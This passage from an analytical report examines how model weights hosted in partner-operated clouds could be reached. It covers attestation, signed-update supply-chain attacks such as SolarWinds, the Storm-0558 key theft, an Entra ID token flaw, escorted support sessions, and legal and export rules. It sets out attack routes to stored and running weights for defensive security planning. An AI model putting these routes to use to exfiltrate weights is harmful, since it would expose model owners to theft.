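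GPU memory is physically harder to tap than the separate memory modules beside the processor, because it is in the same sealed package as the chip. The weights are there most of the time once the model is running. But a thief who could fake the attestation would receive the key and wouldn't need to tap the GPU's memory.

In November 2026 Google introduced the first confidential version of the TPU, its own AI chip. Google pairs it with AMD processors rather than its own Axion processor, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. If Google brought this hardware to GDC, it would no longer have to trust NVIDIA with Gemini, but it would still have to trust AMD, one of the two processor makers whose protections the academic teams defeated.

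The table applies the seven ways of reaching weights to the companies that house or run Gemini servers. It leaves out Google because Google already has the weights. The air-gapped column assumes an outside operator and the same chip protections as on a connected server.

| Way to reach the weights | Company that houses a connected server | Outside operator of an air-gapped site |
|---|---|---|
| Reading storage | Encrypted files only | Encrypted files only, unless it controls the key system |
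| Reading a running machine's memory | Closed to administrators | Closed, unless Kubernetes administrators can enter the virtual machine |
| Touching the hardware | Open to a skilled attacker | Open to a skilled attacker |
| Sending a software update | Closed: Google manages the software | Altered software gets no key if someone else controls the approved list |
| Abusing sign-in or key systems | Closed if Google alone releases keys | Unclear: depends on who runs the local key system |
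| Using a support session | Little to gain, Google manages the software | The operator does the support work itself |
| Serving a legal order | Can hand over the server, not the key | Can hand over the server, and the key if it can get it |

### Microsoft's disconnected models

Microsoft announced a comparable product in February 2026. The company extended Foundry Local, its software for running AI models on a customer's own machines, to support large models at sites with no outside connection. Phillips writes in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* that "qualified customers" can run large multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text, on their own NVIDIA hardware.

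The announcement names none of these models. They could all be open-weight, like those OpenAI released in 2025, or they could include closed models from Microsoft or OpenAI. TechTarget reported that Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models had no on-premises version when Google announced its plans for Gemini. Microsoft may have added one since, but a large model on a disconnected server isn't evidence of that, because the model could be open-weight.

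Microsoft's design gives the customer more control than Google's connected version. At a disconnected site, even the control plane runs on the customer's own hardware, in a virtual machine. Phillips promises support for installation, updates and "operational health" but doesn't explain how Microsoft's engineers would provide it without a connection. A partner could do some of the work. Proximus, a telecom company, plans to offer the disconnected version to customers in Luxembourg.

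Phillips describes at length how the customer keeps control of its data, but doesn't mention confidential computing, attestation or any other way to keep weights from the customer. Open models don't need such protection. Before letting Microsoft put a closed model on a disconnected server in Luxembourg, OpenAI would have to find out who could get the key there.

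## Updates, sign-in systems and support sessions

Even when a partner runs the machines, the technology owner still supplies software updates, has designed the sign-in system, and helps with repairs the partner can't manage. Google, Microsoft or Oracle, or an intruder who had broken into one of these companies, could misuse any of these routes to get at a model's weights. The best-documented incidents involve emails and network software rather than weights, but they show how each route works.

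### Why machines trust a signed update

Machines usually use code signing to tell a genuine update from a forgery. The software maker computes a fingerprint of the finished program and signs it with a private key that nobody else should have. Before installing the update, each customer's machine computes the fingerprint again and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has altered the file on the way, the two don't match and the machine rejects it.

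Checking the maker's signature works well against someone who intercepts an update or offers a fake one for download, but it can't show that the program was harmless when the maker signed it. If an employee or an intruder adds a hidden function before signing, the maker signs it with the rest of the program.

That happened to SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells the network-monitoring program Orion. Hackers whom the United States has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service were in its systems in 2019 or earlier, SecurityWeek reported. They took over the automated build environment, the machines that turn source code into finished programs. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert code there, and between March and June 2020 they sent customers altered updates with genuine signatures.

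About 18,000 of SolarWinds' 300,000 customers downloaded an altered update, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. The attackers then picked their targets. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates that they hacked fewer than 100 customers, at most about one in 180 of those who downloaded the update. SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, but the government's early findings also suggested that few customers were hacked. In a joint statement published by CISA (2021), the US cybersecurity agency, investigators wrote that the attackers had gone further with far fewer than 18,000 customers, including fewer than ten federal agencies identified so far.

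Some customers escaped because they never installed the update. Others had installed it on networks with no outside connection, so the hidden code couldn't contact the attackers' server. Filtering outgoing traffic, as S3NS does with its boundary proxy and Delos does with BSI's monitoring, may offer similar protection. An Alloy partner is more exposed because it has to let Oracle's management traffic through. Even a well-filtered cloud has to accept requests from its own customers, though, and one of those requests could carry instructions for a hidden function.

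### What inspection can catch

Someone who read Orion's source code would probably have found nothing wrong, because the attackers inserted their code during the build. Access to the source is more useful for finding a function that the technology owner's programmers wrote into it. The reviewer still has to recognize the function, and a deliberate weakness can look like an honest mistake. The two Microsoft flaws described below were missing or inadequate checks that Microsoft's own engineers had overlooked, and an outside reviewer with millions of lines to read could easily overlook one too.

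A reproducible build addresses the SolarWinds problem more directly. Building the same source code twice normally produces slightly different files, because the tools record details such as the time and folder names. If the maker removes those differences, anyone with the same source and tools gets an identical file. An operator could then build each update itself and compare its fingerprint with the maker's. If an intruder had added code during the maker's build, the fingerprints would differ, unless the intruder had also altered the operator's machines or a tool that both companies use.

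Reproducible builds don't reveal a harmful function in the source code, so an operator would also need to review the source. The technology owner would have to hand over the source and build tools for every program at each release. That is a lot of work for a platform the size of Azure or Google Cloud, but it may be realistic for the few programs that handle keys and the one that loads the weights.

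An operator can also run the new version beside the old one and look for differences in behavior, as S3NS does in its quarantine. This should catch a hidden function that does the same thing everywhere. But the SolarWinds attackers activated their code on only a handful of networks, and a function that runs only when it finds one laboratory's account name would do nothing in a test cloud without customers. New versions are also supposed to behave differently in some respects, so inspectors have to decide which of many differences matter.

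Technology owners have their own checks. Before a program starts in Google's data centers, a system verifies that its code was reviewed and authorized (Google Cloud, 2020). This makes it harder for one employee, or someone using that employee's stolen account, to introduce harmful code alone. Google's security team monitors exceptions, but customers can't see its logs of them. If Google applies the same check to software it sends to partners, the partners benefit but have to take Google's word that the check worked.

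### What waiting costs

An operator can delay each update, hoping that someone else finds any problem first. The altered Orion update went unnoticed for almost nine months, according to Reuters' *IT firm at centre of global hack says fewer than 18,000 customers*. A three-day delay, like the one once discussed for S3NS, would have made no difference. An operator that waited six months would still have installed the first altered version in September 2020, about three months before the public warning.

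During those months the operator would also have missed every genuine fix. An unpatched machine can become easier to attack once a fix is released, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Only a small share of newly published flaws would affect any particular cloud, but one may be enough for an attacker.

The operator may not know which repairs are urgent. Cloud companies don't always publish flaws in their own infrastructure that customers don't need to act on, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts. This is tolerable when one company runs all the machines and can fix them itself. But an operator running licensed software does need to act, so it depends on the technology owner to warn it privately.

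An attacker who controls the build system can label an altered update as an urgent security fix. This is a risk of installing security fixes quickly and holding back new features for longer, though that policy otherwise seems sensible.

### The stolen Microsoft signing key

Sign-in systems also use signatures. When an employee signs in to a cloud, the identity system issues a token, a short signed statement of who the employee is. Email, storage and other services accept the token if its signature matches a public key they trust. Anyone who has the private signing key can create their own tokens and enter as somebody else without a password.

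In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a Microsoft signing key to forge sign-in tokens. The group, which investigators connect to the Chinese government, read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. Its staff replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the procedure was linked to a major outage. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's business email service checked tokens made the service accept tokens signed with it. With both the key and the flaw, the attackers could have opened essentially any mailbox in the service, anywhere in the world.

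According to *Compromised Microsoft Key*, by the security firm Wiz, the key could have worked not only for email but also for some users of SharePoint, Teams and OneDrive, and for some applications that Microsoft's customers had built. Microsoft says the attackers used it only for email. These accounts are compatible, because Wiz was working out what the key could do and Microsoft was reporting what it had seen. But Wiz also points out that forged tokens leave no record in the system that normally issues them, and that many applications didn't log enough to reveal their use afterwards.

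The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's security staff had written their own alert, using a log of mailbox access that Microsoft included only in a more expensive license. A partner that keeps its own logs might similarly notice an intruder that the technology owner has missed.

Microsoft still isn't sure how it lost the key. In an addendum dated March 2024, Microsoft (2023) gives its leading hypothesis, which is that operational errors let the key leave the secure signing environment and the attackers then found it in a debugging environment through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft had earlier written that the key was probably in a crash dump, a copy of memory that a computer saves when it fails. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Microsoft never found a crash dump containing the key, and that the company had investigated 46 hypotheses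 without establishing what happened.

Microsoft has since moved the signing of consumer tokens into confidential virtual machines, and was moving its business identity system there too, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing with Azure Confidential VMs Following Storm-0558 Breach* (2025).

### A token that worked for every customer

*One Token to rule them all* describes a flaw that a security researcher found in July 2025 in Entra ID, the identity system that Microsoft's business customers use. Exploiting it didn't require a stolen key. Microsoft's own services sometimes act for a user, for instance when the email service looks up a colleague's details. To do this, they used undocumented "Actor tokens", which let a service holding one impersonate users. An older interface to the user directory accepted these tokens but didn't check which customer they came from.

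The researcher could therefore request an Actor token in a test account and use it to pose as a user of another company. The attack required that company's identification number, which is public, and a number identifying one of its users. Microsoft assigned the user numbers in sequence, so an attacker could guess one in minutes or hours. The attacker could then look up the company's most powerful administrators and impersonate one of them.

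None of these steps left a trace in the victim's logs until the attacker changed something. The tokens lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them. Microsoft had a fix in place worldwide three days after the report and found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

If a laboratory had kept its weights in Azure, an attacker with these powers could have granted themselves access to its storage. They might also have been able to change the permissions on the encryption key, as in the earlier example of the stolen AWS account. A key system outside Azure with its own sign-in would have kept the stored weights unreadable, provided that it didn't accept Microsoft's tokens as proof of identity.

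### Whether separate clouds were exposed

These two incidents are a useful test of whether a separate control plane protects a partner-operated cloud. Microsoft runs or licenses several "national clouds" that are separate from its public cloud, including the Chinese cloud that 21Vianet operates.

As far as is known, the 2023 attackers didn't reach any of them. The victims' accounts were in the public cloud, and Microsoft (2023) states that "No other environment was impacted". The attackers may have found what they wanted in the public cloud and not tried the key elsewhere, so this doesn't prove that it would have failed there. The account is also Microsoft's own, and Microsoft had to correct an earlier statement about the incident.

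The researcher who found the 2025 flaw thought an attacker probably couldn't have used it to cross from the public cloud into a national cloud. National clouds sign tokens with their own keys, so a token from the public cloud should be worthless there. But the researcher had no account in a national cloud and couldn't test this. The researcher also thought, again without testing it, that an attacker inside a national cloud could probably have crossed from one customer to another, because the same faulty software would have been running there.

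Separate signing keys therefore probably help a good deal against an intruder in the technology owner's cloud, but they do little about flaws in the shared software. An attacker who wanted to exploit the 2025 flaw in Azure's public cloud only had to open an account. In Delos, which sells to the German public sector, the attacker would first have had to become a customer or take over a customer's account. But Microsoft could repair its own cloud in three days, while a partner that inspects updates might have taken longer.

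Customers can weaken the separation, for instance by inviting guests from Microsoft's global cloud into Azure in China. An attacker who took over a guest's global account might be able to enter the Chinese cloud with that guest's permissions. A laboratory with weights in a separate cloud would do better to create new accounts there for its administrators, even though this means another set of passwords and security keys.

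The security of the signing keys also depends on who creates them. S3NS controls the identity system and the roots of trust in its cloud, so a thief would have to get the keys from S3NS rather than Google. If a technology owner created a partner's keys and kept copies, an intruder at its headquarters could steal them all at once.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

A technology owner with no account in a partner's cloud can still run commands there if the partner's staff type them in. In July 2025, the investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed that the US Defense Department had used a similar arrangement with Microsoft for nearly a decade.

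The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft had engineers all over the world, including in China, and considered it too expensive to hire enough Americans to replace them. Instead, it used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who worked in the system on the engineers' behalf.

For example, an engineer in China would file a ticket to repair a fault, and an escort in the United States would pick it up and meet the engineer on a video call. The engineer briefly explained the job and sent the commands, which the escort copied and pasted into the government's cloud. Microsoft could therefore accurately say that its foreign staff had no direct access.

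Many escorts didn't know what they were pasting. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour and required a security clearance, while technical skills were only "highly preferred". Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of requests a month from engineers in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would have no way of knowing if a script named "fix_servers.sh" was actually harmful.

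Microsoft's defenders have a case, though. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort system, said that escorts received training and that audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. Microsoft also had a review process for requests. Erickson thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and ProPublica found no proof that any of these engineers had attacked the government. But command logs are useful only if someone who understands the commands reviews them, preferably in time to prevent damage.

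The government changed the rules fairly quickly. Microsoft announced in July 2025 that it would stop using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds. In August the department sent the company a letter of concern and opened an investigation. ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the department. The plan did not mention foreign engineers, although Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement.

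New requirements followed in September, ProPublica reported. Only people from "non-adversarial" countries may work on the department's clouds, and their escorts must be technically qualified in the system concerned. Cloud companies must also log the commands, the settings changed, and the names and countries of both the worker and the escort. In December, President Trump signed a law barring anyone based in China or another adversarial country from the Pentagon's cloud systems (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*).

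The September rules are weaker than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's July demand that no engineer from any foreign country maintain the department's systems, and they still allow escorts. For an owner of model weights, the requirement that escorts understand the technology matters more than the ban on certain countries, because an engineer anywhere can send a harmful command.

Arvato's administrators at Delos are presumably much better qualified than an escort hired for a security clearance. Because they run the platform every day, they have a better chance of noticing an odd instruction. But they would call Microsoft about faults they didn't understand, and in those cases they would be little better able than the escort to judge the instructions they were given.

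### Oracle's controls on its own engineers

Oracle has a more elaborate answer, Operator Access Control, which it developed for Exadata Cloud@Customer, a database system housed in the customer's building but maintained by Oracle. Oracle (2024) describes the procedure. It is unclear whether Alloy partners can use Operator Access Control.

By default, no account on the equipment allows remote login. An Oracle engineer who needs to make a repair asks the customer for access and specifies how much is needed. If the customer agrees, the software creates a temporary account that works only with that engineer's physical security key. The customer can usually see the engineer's commands and keystrokes within about 30 seconds. The customer can also end the session at any time, which closes the connection, removes the account and stops every program the engineer started.

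There are five levels of access. At the diagnostic level, the engineer can read logs and run commands from an approved list, which Oracle says creates no risk to customers' data. The next level allows configuration changes and restarts, which could take the system offline. In each case the engineer works inside a restricted environment that hides the rest of the machine.

The upper levels are less reassuring for anyone with weights in memory. Engineers with hypervisor access may use every option of virsh, a standard tool for managing virtual machines, including one that saves a virtual machine's memory to a file. The restricted environment might block this, but a weight owner should want that tested. Full access removes the restrictions, though Oracle says it never includes access to the customer's own virtual machines. Oracle acknowledges that full access can expose data and that an engineer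 who has it could stop the audit logs from leaving the system. Oracle keeps a separate log at the server through which its engineers connect, but Oracle controls that log.

An engineer would need full access to fix faults in drivers, hardware or the core of the operating system, which are quite likely on a server full of GPUs.

Operator Access Control covers people but not automated software. Oracle's systems keep a permanent connection to the equipment and can send it commands without the customer approving each one. The approval procedure wouldn't stop an intruder who controlled those systems.

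Customers also need somebody available at all hours. Oracle wants them to answer requests within 15 minutes, and advises those that can't to approve requests in advance. The other protections still apply to a preapproved session, but nobody has considered whether that particular session is necessary.

### Google's rules

In its own cloud, Google relies more on colleagues checking each other. Under rules Google Cloud published in October 2020, which may have changed since, employees have no access to customer data by default. An employee who needs access must use an approved device and a physical security key, and give a reason such as a support ticket or an outage. Some tools also require another qualified employee's approval.

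Customers can sign up to approve staff access themselves. Under the rules, this applies to front-line and technical support staff, but it doesn't clearly extend to the engineers who build and repair the underlying services. Support staff mostly see harmless details, such as the names of storage folders. During an outage, engineers can open customer data directly, using tools that record what they did and why.

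These rules would make it hard for one dishonest Google employee to copy a model unnoticed. They would do less to stop Google itself from deciding to copy one, because Google employs both the person who makes a request and the person who approves it.

On PREMI3NS, S3NS would have to apply comparable rules to its own administrators, so that no one could open a server holding a laboratory's weights without a second administrator's cooperation. The laboratory would need to know whether such a rule covers the hypervisor or only customers' files.

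### What stays open when a partner runs the cloud

The table applies when the partner's staff administer the machines and the technology owner supplies software and advice. The last row applies only when the laboratory also controls the key system.

| Safeguard | What it closes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Code signing | Forged updates and changes made in transit | Code added before the owner signs |
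| Reproducible builds with source review | Code added during the build, and any harmful source code that reviewers recognize | Weaknesses that look like mistakes |
| Behavior comparison | Functions that act in every installation | Functions that wait for one customer or date |
| Delay | Problems that others discover in time | Known flaws that the operator hasn't yet patched |
| Filtering traffic to the technology owner | Hidden functions that use that connection | Transfers through a customer's account |
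| Separate signing keys | Tokens forged with a key from the owner's cloud | Flaws in the shared software and theft of the partner's own keys |
| Approved and recorded support sessions | Unannounced visits by the owner's engineers | Commands the supervisor doesn't understand, and automated commands |
| Key release tied to attestation | Altered software in the protected machine, and administrators reading its memory | Flaws in approved software and attacks on the chips |

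The operator's staff apply most of these safeguards to the technology owner. Only attested key release directly restrains the operator's own administrators as well.

A laboratory could ask for a version of Oracle's procedure that protects its weights. The laboratory would receive a request whenever anyone from either company wanted to log in to a server holding the weights, and it could see the commands and end the session. It would have to build this on a system that the operator couldn't switch off, and have qualified staff available at all hours to answer within 15 minutes. The customer would also have to accept that a broken server in its own country might stay broken until someone at a foreign AI company approved the repair.

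## Legal orders and export rules

Even if a laboratory approves every login, a court order can still take its weights through anyone able to read them. The French Senate questioned Microsoft under oath about such orders on June 10, 2025. Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's approval, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. Microsoft's representatives said the company would "provide the data" if compelled, according to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*.

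In May 2026 a National Assembly inquiry chaired by Philippe Latombe, who had questioned the S3NS venture in 2022, put similar questions to Microsoft, Google and AWS, also under oath. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, told the inquiry that Microsoft contests all such requests in court (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She said it had never handed over a European public administration's data, and that she knew of one case in three years involving a private company. AWS said it had not given the American government any data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Google's representative said that Google cooperates with judges wherever it does business.

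De Bilbao also said Microsoft couldn't comply if the customer held the encryption keys, if confidential computing protected the data, or if the data was in a cloud with the SecNumCloud qualification. In the last case another company runs the machines, so whether Microsoft could be made to comply depends on what American law counts as control.

### Possession, custody or control

Under the CLOUD Act, a provider must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are. The Act doesn't define the phrase. *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) looks for the phrase's meaning in older cases where courts used the same words.

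One line of cases began with a drug investigation in the 1980s. American prosecutors served a subpoena on the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records held in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign law forbade it to produce them. A court held the bank in contempt anyway, and an appeals court upheld the use of the subpoena.

Hemmings and colleagues distinguish legal control, such as a contractual right to the data, from day-to-day control, such as an administrator's account. A company with neither is unlikely to have to produce anything, while complete control of either kind alone would probably be enough to require it to. Courts have to judge the cases in between.

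A legal opinion by the Universität zu Köln similarly distinguishes between American courts that ask whether a company has a legal right to the data and those that ask whether it can get them in practice. In one case the opinion quotes, an employee who could have a branch's records sent to head office for any business purpose had enough control to have them sent on to the government. The German interior ministry commissioned the opinion, which dates from March 2025, according to ayedo's *US Access to Cloud Data*.

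The American and German lawyers mostly agree about what the law says. The Justice Department maintains that the Act restated an old principle and brought no new companies under American jurisdiction, and Hemmings and colleagues also find that it mainly confirmed earlier rulings. The Cologne opinion raises more concerns about how a European company would defend itself. The Act lets a provider object that complying with an order would break another country's law, but only if that country has a special agreement with the United States. When the opinion was written, only Britain and Australia had signed one.

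### Licensors, shareholders and suppliers of code

De Bilbao confirmed that Microsoft has no shares in Bleu and no part in running it. Microsoft therefore has neither kind of control, unless the license gives it a right to customers' files. Without that right, an American order to Microsoft should not obtain weights stored at Bleu.

Google has a minority stake in S3NS, within SecNumCloud's ownership limits. Its representative told the Assembly that the stake comes with an observer's seat but no vote or veto. Google therefore can't instruct S3NS to send it a file. Amazon, however, owns the company that runs its European Sovereign Cloud, and according to the Cologne opinion, American courts would probably treat a parent as controlling its subsidiary because the parent can give it instructions.

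The ability to supply code is harder to classify. Suppose an American court ordered Google to write an update that copied a customer's files out of PREMI3NS. Google would have no legal right to those files, and S3NS could reject the update, so Google couldn't promise to deliver them. A court that looked at practical ability might still order Google to try. There is little precedent. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI withdrew after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court ruled on the question.

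Oracle is more exposed to legal orders than Google or Microsoft because its engineers log in to Alloy regions to make repairs. If an engineer can read a server's memory, Oracle arguably has the practical ability to obtain the data in it.

A company can also give up its own access. The Cologne opinion concludes that a provider that stores only encrypted data and keeps no key probably no longer has control of it. But American companies must preserve material that they know may matter in a court case, and a provider that shut itself out could face fines or criminal penalties for failing to preserve it. This seems a bigger risk for AWS, which locks its staff out of servers it runs, than for Microsoft, which never had access at Bleu.

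| Supplier | Connection to the cloud | Likely result of an American order for stored files |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, at Bleu | License only | Nothing to produce |
| Google, at S3NS | License, minority stake and observer's seat | Nothing to produce, unless a court orders an update and S3NS installs it |
| Oracle, at an Alloy partner | License and remote repairs | Probably whatever its engineers can read |
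| Amazon, in its European cloud | Owns the operating company | Must instruct its subsidiary, which can produce only what it can read |

These results are inferences from the test, and no court appears to have applied it to a partner-operated cloud.

An American court could also issue an order directly to the operator if the operator did enough business in the United States. The Cologne opinion describes a German software company that had no American office or staff but had sold to 156 American customers through its website. An appeals court found that these sales were enough for the company to be sued in the United States. If an American laboratory stored its weights with S3NS, S3NS would have an American customer, which might make it easier to bring S3NS before an American court in a dispute about those weights.

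Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has also let American intelligence agencies demand data about foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Since 2024 it has covered any service provider with access to equipment that stores or carries communications. That wording could include Oracle's repair engineers but hardly fits a licensor with no access. The section was due to expire on April 20, 2026, and Latombe said in May that Congress was debating the law again, so its present form is uncertain. Under a presidential order, the agencies can also collect data abroad by exploiting security flaws, which requires no company's help.

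### Whether the CLOUD Act covers weights

The Cologne opinion says that providers can be made to disclose messages, documents stored in the cloud and customer records, but not other business data. Weights that a laboratory uploaded to rented storage would probably count as stored documents. Google's Gemini weights on its own machines look more like business data, which prosecutors would have to seek under other laws.

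The law covers storage and computing services only if they are offered to the general public, so an airline that runs servers for its own customers falls outside it. Delos might too, because it sells only to the German public sector.

Authorities generally need a judge's approval to demand contents, and good reason to think that the contents are evidence of a crime. Model weights would seldom be such evidence, though they might be in a prosecution for stealing them.

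The Act adds very little risk for an American laboratory that hosts its weights abroad. OpenAI already has its weights in the United States and answers to American courts, so prosecutors who wanted a copy wouldn't need to go through Delos. A European developer such as Mistral AI faces more risk if it keeps closed weights in a cloud that an American company controls.

### Orders to the operator

The operator's own government is a more serious concern for an American laboratory. De Bilbao pointed out that the European Union's e-Evidence rule, adopted in 2023, lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider directly to preserve or produce electronic evidence. As with the CLOUD Act, the location of the data doesn't matter. Belgian courts had already required Yahoo! and Skype to produce evidence stored outside Belgium, according to Hemmings and colleagues.

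European authorities routinely use such powers. Google's representative told the Assembly that the company receives nearly 15,000 requests a year in France and answers 80 percent of them. The rest fail because the content has gone, the account has closed or the request was badly written. The requests presumably concern people's accounts and messages rather than AI models, but S3NS and Bleu are subject to the same French judges.

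A French judge investigating a fraud could order S3NS to preserve and hand over the files of the model the suspects had used. If S3NS's staff could use the decryption key, the court and its technical experts would receive working weights. If the laboratory held the key and released it only to attested machines, S3NS could produce only encrypted files. The judge might then turn to the laboratory's French office, if it had one.

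Under France's Internal Security Code, authorized agents of the security services can require a company that supplies encryption to hand over the means of decryption within 72 hours, unless the company shows that it can't. An operator that runs the key system could find this harder to show than one that has never held the key.

The French state is also the largest shareholder in Thales, which controls S3NS. This stake lets the government apply pressure without involving a judge, though it doesn't give officials direct access to S3NS's systems.

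A dispute over BlackBerry in the United Arab Emirates shows the pressure a regulator can put on a foreign technology company. In August 2010 the telecommunications regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and web services that October, objecting that a foreign company managed the data abroad. Shortly before the deadline it called off the ban, saying that the services now complied with Emirati rules, but it didn't publish what had changed.

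The regulator could make that threat because the phones relied on two licensed telecom companies, du and Etisalat (now e&). Both now have or plan to have Oracle Alloy clouds. The episode shows that the regulator could stop a service, but it doesn't show that the regulator could demand a file. Still, an operator whose whole business depends on a government license would find it hard to refuse a request for weights that its staff could read.

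### The American rule on model weights

Legal orders can force a company to hand over model weights, and export controls can forbid it to send them abroad. In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export certain model weights and added new controls on chips.

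The requirement covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule exempted open weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Each stronger open model would therefore have freed some closed models from control. BIS also planned strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad.

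On May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, and in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that it was still legally in effect (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). A laboratory that sent advanced weights abroad without a license during that year was relying on the government's promise not to enforce the requirement.

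Gayed (2026), who writes for an investors' newsletter, reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that BIS has formally repealed the rule. Gayed also mentions an exemption for American companies in five countries. The same exemption appears in a BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, so the repeal was probably part of that rule.

### What governs transfers in December 2026

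If the repeal was complete, no American license requirement now applies to closed weights as such. BIS (2026) describes the November rule as covering remote access to advanced chips and servers. The changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) likewise concern chips, data centers and related technology, so a laboratory can probably send its weights to S3NS or Delos without a license.

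Broader restrictions still apply to embargoed countries and to companies on government blacklists. One of these, the Affiliates Rule, extends the blacklist to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. The government had suspended the rule, but it was due to take effect on November 10, 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). If the rule took effect, a laboratory would have to check the operator's owners as well as the operator.

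The November rule could also make it harder for a partner to get chips. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, subject to reporting. Microsoft could therefore equip its own data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company could equip one that ran Microsoft's software. A Singaporean agency that wanted to buy its own server for Gemini might also need a license.

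The same rule requires a license for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. A Gulf operator that rented GPUs to a Chinese customer could put its chip supply at risk.

The November rule restored earlier license requirements for chips going to a group of countries that has long included Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In July 2026, however, BIS gave the UAE more favorable treatment, as Miller & Chevalier report, so UAE operators may now face fewer restrictions than Saudi ones. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, Core42's parent, and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips each. It said only that they had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. American law generally keeps the terms of individual licenses confidential, so a laboratory would need to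 ask the license holder whether those requirements limit who may administer the machines.

The Trump administration also wants American companies to sell models abroad. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies can receive federal support for packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications that they propose. In each proposal, the companies must state who will build, own and operate the data centers and include security measures for the models. The proposal must also comply with existing export controls. The order doesn't bar foreign operators, so a partner-operated cloud could qualify.

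### Whether handing over administration is an export

American export rules cover more than goods that cross a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer, that can count as an export to the engineer's country. Showing it to a foreigner abroad can count as a re-export.

If the license requirement for weights returned, an operator's access to them could therefore matter as well as the location of its servers. An S3NS administrator who copied weights out of memory would have received them. It is less clear whether an administrator who could read the weights but never did would also have received them, because the rules refer to inspection that actually reveals the technology. A laboratory would also have to consider administrators' nationalities, since a Chinese citizen on the operator's staff in Paris could raise a different licensing problem than a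 French citizen would.

The rules generally don't treat sending or storing unclassified technology as an export if strong encryption protects it all the way from sender to recipient and nobody else has the key. This fits encrypted files on an operator's disks better than a running model, because the machine has to decrypt the weights to run it. A laboratory that used confidential computing could argue that it was both sender and recipient and that the operator never received anything, but this would work only if BIS accepted the argument.

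For now, a handover is more likely to require a license because of the chips than because of the model weights. The rules treat a change of end user within a country as a transfer, even if the equipment stays where it is. If Microsoft turned over one of its Malaysian data centers to a local operator, as Amazon did when it sold its Beijing servers to Sinnet, the local company could become the new end user, and the exemption for American firms might no longer apply. Microsoft might then need a license for the transfer.

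## Does the partner model add or remove parties?

Whether a partner-operated cloud lets more companies copy a model depends mostly on who owns the model. If a French ministry moves its own model from Google's public cloud to S3NS, Google loses its access and S3NS gains it. If OpenAI puts a closed model on an ordinary Delos server, Delos and Arvato gain a way to reach the weights, while Microsoft keeps the copies it already hosts.

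### The cases side by side

The table assumes that a laboratory with no ties to the other companies puts a closed model on an ordinary machine in each cloud and leaves the master key in the cloud's own key system. In the two Google Distributed Cloud rows, the laboratory uses Google's confidential servers instead and lets Google decide how to release the key.

"Alone" means a company could get a usable copy without help. "Jointly" means a second company would have to help, or its inspection would have to fail. D marks what a company or agency has documented, and I marks an inference. A dash means nobody has publicly linked a closed model with that cloud.

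| Cloud | Technology owner | Operator | Key holder by default | Owner of closed weights there | Technology owner's reach | Local company's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure in China | Microsoft (D) | 21Vianet (D) | 21Vianet (I) | Microsoft, for speech models (I) | Alone, by update (I) | Alone (I) |
| AWS in Beijing | Amazon (D) | Sinnet (D) | Sinnet (I) | – | Alone, by update (I) | Alone (I) |
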